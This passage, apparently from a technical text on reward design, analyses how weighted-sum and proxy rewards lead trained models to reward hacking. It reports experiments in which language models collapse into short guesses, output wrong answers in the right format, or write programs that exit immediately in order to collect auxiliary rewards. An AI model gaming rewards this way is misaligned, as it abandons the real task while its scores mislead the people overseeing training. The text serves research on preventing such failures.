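At first the system uses spare resources, and both scores rise. It then takes resources from diversity and well-being, which still raises both until all four attributes reach 5. The proxy keeps rising beyond that point, so training continues, and someone watching only the proxy would see steady progress while true utility drops to 14.1, well below where it started.

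The running example has a missing metric too, the usefulness of the agents' messages, which is at its minimum under Quick.

In the table, the floor at zero limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when two conditions hold, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below whatever level you choose. The first condition, compactness, roughly means that if you keep changing the world in any one direction, the result eventually becomes either impossible or worse than any given level. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

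One of Neth's two objections to this result, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, is that it doesn't show that harm will occur, because the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute may not be low enough to cause it. Neth considers two goods, x and y, which cannot be negative and must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Optimising the proxy leads to y = 0 and x of about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25. That is a loss if the world starts at (3, 3), where utility is 6, but a small gain if it starts at (2, 2), where utility is 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

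The other objection is that the theorem requires compactness, which excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Yet we can squeeze x + y into the range from 0 to 1 without changing which states are better than others, and optimising x still leads to the same lopsided result.

Neth proposes two simpler conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every state with the highest possible true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. The proxy's optimum then can't be a true optimum, because it has every omitted attribute at its minimum. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current state. Fully optimising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing.

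The recommender meets both conditions. If well-being is zero, the other three attributes can add up to at most 17.3, less than the starting total of 18. Designers can apply this test without writing down the full true objective, by asking whether they would accept losing something the reward omits completely in exchange for the best possible result on everything else.

These results describe where optimisation ends, but real training usually stops earlier. In the recommender example, stopping at the third row would have been ideal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either preventing the system from changing the omitted attributes or updating the proxy regularly as the state of the world changes. Neth replies that both remedies require people to measure, or at least keep track of, the attributes they left out because they were hard to measure. Stopping when the intended result starts to get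 worse requires less information, but people still have to notice the decline in time.

### A wrong exchange rate

A reward can also include every relevant metric but still trade them off at the wrong rate. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) calls such a reward a tradeoff proxy. The true objective and the proxy both increase with every attribute, but they may do so at different rates.

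Cross and colleagues prove that, if the attributes can take only a limited range of values, the possible harm depends on the worst point of the Pareto front. For any given level of true value, some tradeoff proxy will drive true value to that level or below, whatever the optimiser and starting point, if and only if the Pareto front includes a point whose true value is that low. In their example, a restaurant's AI system has accurate data on meals served and customer satisfaction, and its objective increases with both. For some such objectives, the highest-scoring plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction altogether.

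How much a given error costs depends on the shape of the front. Cross and colleagues mention a true objective f = 2a + b and a proxy g = a + 2b, which have the same two attributes and swapped weights. Suppose neither attribute can be negative:

| What is possible | Proxy's choice (a, b) | True value there | Best true value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b at most 1 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
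| a² + b² at most 1 | (0.45, 0.89) | 1.79 | 2.24 | 20% |
| a and b each at most 1 | (1, 1) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0% |

In the first case the front is a straight line, and maximising the proxy gives the opposite end from maximising the true objective. In the second the front is a quarter circle, so maximising the proxy gives a compromise that is not too far from the right one. In the third the attributes don't conflict, so the weights don't matter.

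On a straight front, a tiny error in the weights can move the outcome from one end to the other with little loss in the true objective. If the true objective were 1.01a + b and the proxy a + 1.01b, maximising them would lead to opposite ends, but using the proxy would lose only about 1% of the true objective's value.

When both objectives are weighted sums of scores that can't be negative, a short calculation limits the loss. Suppose every proxy weight is between m and M times the true weight. Then the proxy value of any outcome is also between m and M times its true value. If x is the proxy's optimum and y the true optimum,

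M·f(x) ≥ g(x) ≥ g(y) ≥ m·f(y),

so x keeps at least m/M of the best possible true value. With the swapped weights, m is 0.5 and M is 2, which guarantees a quarter. If the designers omit a metric, its proxy weight is zero, so m is zero and the guarantee disappears. This is one reason to worry more about missing metrics than about moderately wrong weights.

The same reasoning applies to the accuracy weights of 0.50 and 0.56. If the weighting with 0.56 were the true objective, ending up with Quick instead of Careful would lower the sum by only 0.010 out of 0.638, and nobody would mind. The designers do mind, so their true objective must either give accuracy much more weight than 0.56 or not be a weighted sum at all.

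The theorem of Cross and colleagues shows only that harmful tradeoff proxies exist. They say it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. Including every metric ensures that full optimisation ends on the Pareto front, but Quick is also on that front.

### What happened in experiments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of very different sizes and measured the true reward. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks obtained less true reward. In four of those five, the decline was abrupt because networks above a certain size learned a different kind of behaviour.

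Four of the proxies had the right metrics and a wrong weight:

| Task | What the proxy gave too little weight | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes | Yes, abruptly |
| Pandemic | Health costs | No |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement | No |

The Riverraid proxy did cause harm when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer. The true reward at first rose along with the proxy, but later fell. A test that varies only the size of the network can therefore miss a bad weight.

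The other five proxies replaced a metric, omitted one or measured it in too few places, and four of them led to harm. In one traffic task, average speed replaced commute time. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little, while large ones stopped it from merging. In the pandemic task, one proxy omitted the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see many signs of illness. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low but incurred a political cost.

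As networks grew, one of the four proxies with wrong weights made the intended result worse, compared with four of the five proxies with other errors. This fits the calculation above, but nine hand-made proxies are too few to establish a pattern, and the result also depends on how wrong each weight was.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the harmful proxies were simply bad measures of the true reward. They found that most had a clear positive correlation with it, even for the trained agents, and reward hacking still occurred. Checking that a weighted sum rises and falls with the true objective on existing behaviour therefore doesn't show that the sum is safe to optimise.

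Laidlaw and colleagues returned to three of these simulators and added a language-model task. They tested a remedy that follows from their definition, which is to penalise the policy for moving away from the base policy. Training maximises

proxy return − λ·√D, with λ = σ·√(1 − r²).

Here D (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new policy's situations and actions differ from the base policy's. σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy, and r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward. A perfect correlation needs no penalty, while a correlation of 0.5 gives λ = 0.87σ. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the proxy return rises by more than the penalty, the true reward rises too, as long as the new policy never does anything the base policy would never do.

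They tried several versions of the penalty, some with a different measure of distance. The table gives the true reward for the most successful version in each task. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
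| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, every proxy led to a result worse than the base policy. With one, every result was better than the base policy, and in the traffic and glucose tasks it came close to what training on the true reward achieved. In the pandemic task most of the possible improvement was lost. The figures are also somewhat flattering, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and designers who can't measure the true reward can't choose it that way. (In the glucose task they treat the patient's health as the true reward and the cost of insulin as the proxy's concern. Pan and colleagues describe a proxy based on health and a true reward based on cost.)

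Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) propose a more cautious method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They train the policy against the worst reward function that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy. One version is designed for uncertain weights. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known metrics and looks for the most damaging weights, which also shows designers which weights the policy is most vulnerable to. Across five environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues. Someone still has to choose the correlation, and a lower value gives more protection but makes the policy follow the proxy less closely.

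Most of this evidence comes from simulators and small networks, but Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a similar effect in a language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained with GRPO. Its reward was a weighted sum, the score from a learned model of human preferences minus a penalty of λ for every 100 tokens. They trained it with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each.

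The length penalty made answers shorter, as intended. It also made the model express more confidence and give fewer correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty (λ = 0), confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the change. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

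Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. Suppose developers change a reward to remove one bias, then test the new reward on a fixed collection of responses. They cannot reliably tell from any score on that collection whether the change helped, moved the problem to another trait or made things worse, even if they know the true reward of every response. The harm appears in the responses that the model gives after training on the new reward, so developers have to examine those responses, including for traits other than the one they meant to fix. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for removing such biases and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had succeeded.

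How soon hacking appears can also depend on how often the model earns reward for correct solutions. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), language models that had begun to solve problems properly went back to hacking sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count in each update.

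## How easy terms crowd out the hard one in training

Training can strengthen only what a model already tries, so the share of correct solutions matters. If correct answers are rare while short or tidy ones are common, most of the reward comes from the auxiliary terms for brevity and tidiness. The model can then drift towards short, tidy answers until it hardly attempts the task, even though every metric measures something the designers want and none is missing.

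### A precedent in economics

Economists met a similar problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, describe a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees only noisy measurements of the results, x1 to xn, and pays

wage = β + α1·x1 + α2·x2 + ... + αn·xn,

which is a fixed salary plus a weighted sum. The worker weighs the expected wage against the effort it costs and the risk of an unlucky measurement. If the cost depends only on total effort, raising the pay for one task draws effort away from the others. Incentive pay therefore affects what people work on as well as how hard they work.

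Workers paid by the item may make more items but lower their quality or neglect the machines. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time on tested skills and less on curiosity and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for tasks that compete with it. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even when some tasks can be measured well.

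*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this result to reward functions. A designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but can't easily reward it for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. Training the car hard on the first task may make it worse at the second. The fixed wage has no direct counterpart in training, because giving every response the same reward produces zero advantages and no learning. The milder advice still applies, so designers may want to reward an easily measured behavior less strongly than they could.

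In these examples, the neglected task is one that nobody can measure well. The answer to a mathematics problem, by contrast, is hard to produce but easy to check. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt the economic model to AI training and argue that even a measured aspect of quality can get too little effort if its weight in the reward is too low.

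In an invented example, an agent splits one unit of effort between accuracy (a) and brevity (b). Its accuracy score is √a and its brevity score is 2√b, so brevity is easier to improve. If the designers value a point of accuracy four times as much as a point of brevity, the best split maximises 4√a + 2√b, which puts 80% of the effort into accuracy. If they train with equal weights, the agent maximises √a + 2√b and puts only 20% into accuracy. The accuracy score drops from 0.89 to 0.45, even though the reward includes an exact measure of accuracy.

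The agent in the example still spends a fifth of its effort on accuracy, because the first bit of effort on either metric has a very large effect. Without that large initial effect, as Wang and Huang note, an agent may put no effort into a metric at all. But a language model in training changes a little after each group of sampled responses, rather than working out the best division of its effort, so we also need to know where those small changes lead.

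### A toy problem with three actions

Li and colleagues answer this for GRPO in a problem small enough to solve exactly. It has one prompt and two metrics, each worth 0 or 1. The primary metric might be correctness and the auxiliary one brevity. The policy chooses among three actions:

- The null action earns neither reward.
- The auxiliary-favouring action always earns the auxiliary reward, as a short guess would.
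- The primary-favouring action is a real attempt at the task, which may fail.

Two parameters set the odds. The compatibility, η, is the chance that a response earns both rewards at once, and it is the same for the short guess and the real attempt. The primary success rate, ρ, is the chance that a real attempt earns the primary reward in the cases where it does not earn both. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the outcomes are:

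| Action | Both | Auxiliary only | Primary only | Neither | Average sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |
| Auxiliary-favouring | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 1.10 |
| Primary-favouring | 10% | 0% | 81% | 9% | 1.01 |

The real attempt succeeds 91% of the time but has a lower average sum than the short guess, because it sometimes earns nothing. In general, the short guess's average sum is higher by (1 − η)(1 − ρ) times the value of earning one reward instead of none.

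The theorem covers any way of combining the two metrics that meets two conditions. The rule must be symmetric, so that earning only the primary reward counts as much as earning only the auxiliary one. Earning one reward must also count for more than earning none, and earning both must count for at least as much as earning one. A plain sum meets both conditions, but a sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 is not symmetric.

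Li and colleagues prove that if both η and ρ are below 1, GRPO's average update eventually drives the probability of the auxiliary-favouring action to 1. This holds for any step size and any starting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. It also holds for GRPO without division by the standard deviation.

A policy that nearly always makes a real attempt can still end up guessing. Suppose η is 0 and a group contains seven real attempts and one short guess. If all the attempts succeed, every response earns 1 and nothing changes. If one attempt fails, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven responses, including the guess, get +0.38. Because the guess never falls below the group's average and a real attempt sometimes does, guessing becomes more likely relative to attempting over many groups.

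The gain can be slow, because the average change in an action's log-probability score is proportional to how often the policy chooses that action. Li and colleagues simulate a policy that starts with 50% null actions, 5% guesses and 45% real attempts. Real attempts become more common at first, since they are frequent and much better than doing nothing. Once the null action has almost disappeared, the attempts compete mainly with guesses and become less common. The guess reaches 99% after 10,235 updates. With other parameters (η = 0.8, ρ = 0.5 and an initial policy that rarely guesses), it takes a million. Someone who watched only the early part of such a run would see task performance improve.

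The theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, which standardises each metric separately. In simulations with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO also ended with the guess when η was below 0.18. Above 0.18, the result depended on the starting policy.

### When the collapse counts as hacking

The theorem establishes which action training selects. Whether that action is the wrong one depends on the true objective. If the designers care only about the primary metric, selecting the guess is reward hacking whenever ρ is above 0. If their true objective is itself a weighted sum, with weights w_P and w_A, the real attempt is better by

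(1 − η)(ρ·w_P − w_A),

so selecting the guess is hacking only if ρ·w_P is greater than w_A. With true weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the odds in the table, the guess is worth 0.19 and the real attempt 0.83. With equal true weights, the guess really is the better action, and training has done what the designers wanted.

A plain sum gives brevity and correctness the same weight, which few designers intend. We could therefore describe the toy failure as another wrong exchange rate and fix it with a smaller auxiliary weight. Under GRPO without division by the standard deviation, this fix works, and training selects the real attempt whenever the ratio w_A/w_P in the reward is below ρ. This weakens the claim that combining the metrics causes the harm.

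Under ordinary GRPO, the safe ratio also depends on the starting policy. Li and colleagues calculated the largest ratio at which training still selects the real attempt when no response can earn both rewards:

| Success rate ρ | No division by standard deviation | GRPO, starting with mostly real attempts | GRPO, starting with mostly guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
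| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.21 | none found |

With GRPO, almost any auxiliary weight below the primary one is safe on easy prompts, but the safe range shrinks on hard prompts and can disappear. In the last cell, even a ratio of 0.001 led to guessing. The cause is the cancellation described earlier for eight wrong answers, which happens whenever every answer in the group is wrong. A real training set mixes easy and hard prompts, so a single weight has to be safe for the hardest of them.

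The toy problem leaves out three things that could make real training safer than the theorem suggests. Its success rate is fixed, so the policy can attempt the task more or less often but can't get better at it. No action earns both rewards reliably, although a plain sum would favour such an action if one existed. Each prompt is also independent, whereas a language model that learns to solve easy problems may become able to solve harder ones.

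### Tests on mathematics and programming

Li and colleagues then trained language models on difficult mathematics problems with correctness and one auxiliary reward. In one setting, the auxiliary reward was for answers shorter than 200 tokens. In the other, it was for a negative final answer, a deliberately planted flaw, since only about 5% of the problems have one. The researchers measured pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four sampled answers is correct:

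| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Plain sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Plain sum, no division by standard deviation | 0.174 | 0.212 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |

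The two sizes refer to Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The differences are far larger than the measurement noise, which Li and colleagues put at about 0.02. They also tried a Pareto method, a Lagrangian method, a rule that gives reward only when both conditions hold, and a gate they designed. Only the gate's results stayed close to those of correctness-only training in all four columns.

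When the plain-sum reward included brevity, both models ended up writing answers of about nine tokens. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, the smaller model replied with a boxed "1" and no working. The model trained only on correctness reached the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens.

The untrained models' pass@4 was only 0.140 and 0.076, so the larger model scored higher after collapsing than before training. But the experiment cut responses off at 512 tokens and the untrained models averaged nearly 500, so many of their solutions probably never reached an answer. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to the starting policy, so the larger model's collapse into short guesses wouldn't count, even though the result was far worse than with correctness-only training.

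Someone who can use only short correct answers might even prefer the plain sum, whereas the planted flaw offers no such benefit. With the plain sum, about 21% of the larger model's responses were both short and correct, compared with 12% after training on correctness alone, because a bare guess is sometimes right.

Programming gave similar results. The primary reward required a program to pass every test, and the auxiliary reward required it to run in under 60 milliseconds. Training on the plain sum made both models worse, lowering pass@4 from 0.176 to 0.096 for the smaller model and from 0.459 to 0.350 for the larger one. Training on correctness alone raised it to 0.325 and 0.593. When the limit was 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met, the models learned to write programs that exit at once, and pass@4 fell to 0.000 and 0.108. MO-GRPO did little better, with 0.016 and 0.123.

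### When a smaller weight helps

The weighting of 0.9 and 0.1 prevented the collapse in one of the four mathematics cases. With the larger model and the reward for negative answers, pass@4 was 0.616, close to the 0.634 for correctness alone, and only 4.1% of the answers were negative. The same weights failed with the smaller model, and with the larger model when the auxiliary reward was for brevity.

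Li and colleagues also varied the weight of the auxiliary negative-answer reward from 0.1 to 0.5 for the smaller model. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and an accuracy of 2% or 3%, compared with 31% when the model was trained on correctness alone.

A wrong exchange rate can't explain these failures. From the accuracy and auxiliary rates that Li and colleagues report, we can calculate the weighted sum that each model earned at the end of training, and compare it with what the correctness-only model would have earned under the same weights:

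| Run with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Sum at end of training | Sum for correctness-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity, 1.7B | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Negative answer, 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Brevity, 4B | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Negative answer, 4B | 0.45 | 0.46 |

In the three collapsed runs, the final model had a lower weighted sum than the correctness-only model, so training failed to reach a policy that scored better under the same weights. But with equal weights, the collapsed models had the higher sum. In the brevity setting with the larger model, for example, the two scores added up to 1.21 for the collapsed model and 0.70 for the correctness-only model.

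These three runs don't fit Li and colleagues' formal definition of multi-reward hacking, because it concerns the policy with the highest combined reward. Li and colleagues argue that standardisation removes the weight on hard prompts. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't test it directly, because every run that doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation uses equal weights. A run without that division and with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would be more informative.

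A penalty for moving away from the original model, a common safeguard, didn't help much either. With a coefficient of 0.01, the plain sum still collapsed in all four mathematics cases. With a coefficient of 1, the models barely changed, and Li and colleagues tried no value in between.

### How a model gets stuck

Yuan and colleagues observed a similar collapse while training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy score fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length terms together therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2.

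The first stage is called profile aliasing, in which responses with very different strengths get the same or nearly the same total. The running example has this problem too. A run that solves its task, sends no messages and uses its whole budget scores 0.50. A run that fails, sends a message at every step and saves 90% of its budget scores 0.47, so the update rule treats the two almost alike.

In the second stage, which Yuan and colleagues call shortcut lock-in, the model improves first on whatever it can learn fastest. Wrong but short and well-formatted answers soon fill most groups. A group with no correct answer gives the model no signal to favour correctness. The longer the model relies on the shortcut, the fewer chances it has to recover.

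The length reward in this experiment was generous, giving full credit up to 2,800 tokens and falling to zero at 3,000, where generation stopped. A response cut off at that limit lost the length reward, failed the format check because it never closed the required tags, and usually had no final answer. A quick wrong answer in the right format always earned 2 points. If q is the chance of finishing a full solution in time, attempting one earns at most 3q points on average, so it beats the quick answer only if q is above two thirds.

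On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the untrained model had a length score of 87 out of 100. On the harder AIME problems it scored 26. Using those scores as a rough estimate of q, full solutions could beat quick guesses on the first set but not on the second. The accuracy results fit this pattern:

| Test | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training on equal weights |
|---|---|---|
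| MATH-500 | 86.4% | 72.0% |
| AMC | 55.3% | 33.8% |
| AIME | 26.0% | 6.8% |

Meanwhile, the average of the three scores (accuracy, format and length) across all tests rose from 46 to 75. A team that judged the model by that average would have considered the training a success.

Doubling the weight on accuracy relative to each of the other terms gave an average accuracy of 45.9%, up from 37.5% with equal weights but still below the 55.9% measured before training. Yuan and colleagues obtained a larger improvement by changing the weights during training.

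The training algorithm also mattered. With the same equal weights, average accuracy was 52.5% under GDPO and 54.3% under PPO, an older method that trains a second network to predict the reward. PPO also improved the format much less than GRPO did, so it avoided most of the damage partly by learning less. All these figures come from single training runs.

### A search agent

A more ordinary project ran into similar trouble. In Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a four-billion-parameter model learns to answer questions by searching a text collection. Its reward was

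R = F1 + w_g·grounding − w_c·cost − w_r·redundancy − w_a·malformed actions.

F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. Grounding measures how much of the answer appears in the retrieved passages. The three penalties discourage using many searches, repeating searches and making invalid tool calls. All of these terms encourage behavior a designer of search agents would want, and none was a planted flaw.

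At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of test questions. By step 1,000, this had fallen to 19.9%, although the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88%. At step 1,302 the run collapsed, with overlong and truncated responses. Verma suspected the length limit and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. According to the book, the agent could collect the behavioural rewards without answering correctly, and those rewards were easier to earn.

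In other runs from the same project, an agent trained on F1 alone also collapsed, around step 600, and made large numbers of useless searches. In that comparison, the agent trained on the full sum survived, though it did worse than one whose behavioural rewards depended on correctness. Verma suggests that several different rewards can keep training going after one stops providing a signal. If so, auxiliary terms can help a run as well as harm it, so removing them isn't a safe default.

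The measurements are also unreliable. Two later evaluations of another agent from the project, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma could not reconcile them. That 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point drop between steps 500 and 1,000. The case is a plausible example of easy terms displacing the hard one in practice, but it can't show how often this happens.

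### Where weighted sums trained well

Many weighted sums don't cause a collapse. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was trained with equal weights on accuracy and format, and it became far more accurate during training. Putting reasoning between tags hardly interferes with solving the problem, so one response can easily earn both rewards. In the toy problem, this corresponds to η close to 1, where the easy action has almost no advantage.

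Yuan and colleagues also report successes. Training DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base with the same three equally weighted rewards that damaged the Qwen model raised its average accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%. However, this model had much less accuracy to lose than Qwen, and its accuracy on AIME, the hardest test, still fell from 0.6% to zero.

Two models trained on open-ended requests with equal weights on helpfulness, correctness and coherence improved on all three metrics. The average score rose from 57.9 to 78.9 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and from 77.8 to 81.0 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The metrics were highly correlated, so improving one was unlikely to come at the expense of another. However, the same learned model provided both the training rewards and the test scores, so these results are stronger evidence that the sum was easy to optimise than that people would prefer the answers.

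Results were mixed when the metrics conflicted. In question answering with citations, weighting correctness and citation quality equally raised the Llama model's correctness from 45.8 to 60.0 on one dataset but lowered it from 21.7 to 14.8 on another. Its citation scores rose on both. One response fluently described a government department and cited a document that contained the right name, but never gave the name.

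The mathematics experiments of Li and colleagues are harsh by comparison. Their 200-token limit was well below the average of over 300 tokens that correctness-only training produced. In the GDPO experiments, which had a 4,000-token limit, the length reward made the models less accurate, but they still solved problems. Llama-3.1-8B also avoided a full collapse under a plain sum with a 128-token limit. It learned to reason within the limit and kept an accuracy of roughly 55% to 62%, compared with 77% for correctness alone. A designer is also unlikely to add a reward for negative answers on purpose, though such a reward resembles an undetected bug in a grading program.

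Larger models gave only limited protection. Li and colleagues' largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had 30 billion parameters and a looser limit of 512 tokens. Under the plain sum of correctness and brevity, it collapsed early to answers of about nine tokens, partly recovered and then fluctuated, ending at 57.9% accuracy compared with 70.8% for correctness alone. With the reward for negative answers, it matched correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to 4.4% accuracy. The successful 0.9 and 0.1 run could have ended the same way had it continued past 500 steps.

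Much larger models solve more problems, so, as in the toy problem, they should be slower to abandon a given task. But developers have a reason to keep choosing harder problems for them, since a group in which every answer is correct gives GRPO no training signal for correctness.

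## Which goals a weighted sum cannot express

The failures so far came from a missing metric, a wrong weight, or training that did not find the best policy for the given weights. Some goals cannot be achieved with a weighted sum even if it includes every metric, training is perfect, and the designers can choose any weights. Suppose the designers in the running example want the team to be as efficient as possible, provided it gets at least half its tasks right. Below that threshold they care only about accuracy, and above it only about efficiency, but a weighted sum trades the two at the same rate everywhere.

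When a goal concerns average scores, as this one does, no single-number reward can express it, even one that is not a weighted sum.

### The theorem

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers a vector reward with k metrics, which gives each policy k expected returns, J1 to Jk. It defines a goal as any rule that ranks all policies using only those k numbers. An ordinary (or Markovian) reward gives a number to each action in each situation, regardless of what happened earlier, and ranks policies by their expected return.

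They prove that if any ordinary reward ranks every policy exactly as the goal does, then some weighted sum of the k metrics, possibly with negative weights, does too. So if no weighted sum reproduces a goal's ranking of policies, no ordinary reward does either.

The proof, like the one for hackable pairs, relies on expected return being linear in the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each situation. Suppose a new reward reproduces the goal. Two policies with the same k returns must tie under the goal, so they must also have the same return under the new reward. Any change in these expected counts that doesn't affect the k returns therefore doesn't affect the new return either. Since all of these returns are linear in the counts, the new return must be a weighted sum of the k returns.

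### Four goals that fail

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four goals. Each has exceptions, but in those cases the goal has lost what made it interesting:

| Goal | How it ranks policies | When an ordinary reward can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the first metric, with later metrics only breaking ties | All metrics that vary rank policies the same way or in exactly opposite ways |
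| Maximin | By the lowest of the scores | The same metric is lowest for every policy |
| Thresholds met | By how many metrics reach their thresholds | For each threshold, all policies reach it or none do |
| Constrained | By the second metric if the first reaches its threshold, otherwise by the first | The two metrics rank policies identically, all policies reach the threshold, or none exceed it |

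A weighted sum cannot express maximin, which ranks options by their lowest score. On accuracy and efficiency alone, Careful scores 0.80 and 0.30 and Quick scores 0.30 and 0.90, so the lowest score is 0.30 for both. A team that picks one of the two styles with equal probability for each run averages 0.55 and 0.60. Maximin ranks this mixture above both styles because its lowest average is 0.55. A weighted sum can't, because the mixture's sum is always halfway between the sums for Careful and Quick.

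A weighted sum cannot express the goal of meeting as many thresholds as possible, because the number of thresholds met changes in jumps. Suppose the only threshold is an accuracy of 0.5, and the team mixes Careful with Idle. As the share of Careful rises from zero, the count stays at zero until the share reaches 62.5%, then jumps to one and stays there. A weighted sum changes at a constant rate, which may be zero, as the share rises.

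The designers' wish for efficiency with an accuracy of at least 0.5 is an example of a constrained goal. It ranks Balanced first, then Careful, Quick and Idle. Balanced scores 0.28 higher than Careful on efficiency and 0.25 lower on accuracy, so a weighted sum ranks Balanced above Careful only if 0.28·w_e > 0.25·w_a. Balanced scores 0.25 higher than Quick on accuracy and 0.32 lower on efficiency, so ranking it above Quick requires 0.25·w_a > 0.32·w_e. No positive weights satisfy both inequalities, and the negative weights that do would put Idle first.

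A weighted sum cannot express a lexicographic goal, however large the weight on the first metric. Suppose accuracy comes first and efficiency only breaks ties. A team that follows Careful in 37.5% of runs and Idle in the rest has an accuracy of 0.30, the same as Quick, and an efficiency of about 0.74. Quick ranks higher because its efficiency is 0.90. If the share of Careful rises to 37.6%, accuracy rises to 0.3008 and the mixture should rank higher, although its efficiency is 0.163 lower than Quick's. A weighted sum ranks it higher only if accuracy has more than 200 times the weight of efficiency. At a share of 37.51% the ratio has to exceed 2,000, and it grows without limit as the lead in accuracy shrinks. Giving efficiency no weight doesn't work either, because the sum would then leave ties unbroken.

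Skalse and Abate's own proof for this case uses the earlier theorem on hackable pairs. A reward that reproduced the lexicographic ranking could never put two policies in the opposite order from the first metric, so it would have to rank all policies exactly as that metric does, including ties.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result about groups of people. Suppose each person's preferences follow a utility function, which gives a number to every outcome, and the group has its own utility function. Suppose also that whenever each person expects the same utility from two lotteries, the group does too. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

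Skalse and Abate point out the parallel, in which the possible runs of a task correspond to the outcomes, the metrics to the people, and the single reward to the group's utility. The condition about lotteries corresponds to their requirement that a goal depend only on the k returns.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover reinforcement learning directly, because it assumes a finite number of outcomes and includes every possible lottery over them. A task may have infinitely many possible runs, and policies can produce only some of the lotteries over those runs. Skalse and Abate note that Harsanyi's conclusion can fail under these looser conditions, so they needed to prove a separate theorem, which, like Harsanyi's, doesn't help anyone choose the weights.

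### What it means to express a goal

The theorem requires the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly, including pairs of bad ones. Under a weaker standard, the desired policy only has to be optimal, and almost any policy can meet it. If a policy is stationary and deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation, designers can make it optimal by assigning a reward of 0 to each action it would take and −1 to every other action.

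They could make Balanced optimal this way, but they would have to know in advance what Balanced does in every situation, and the reward would not use the four metrics.

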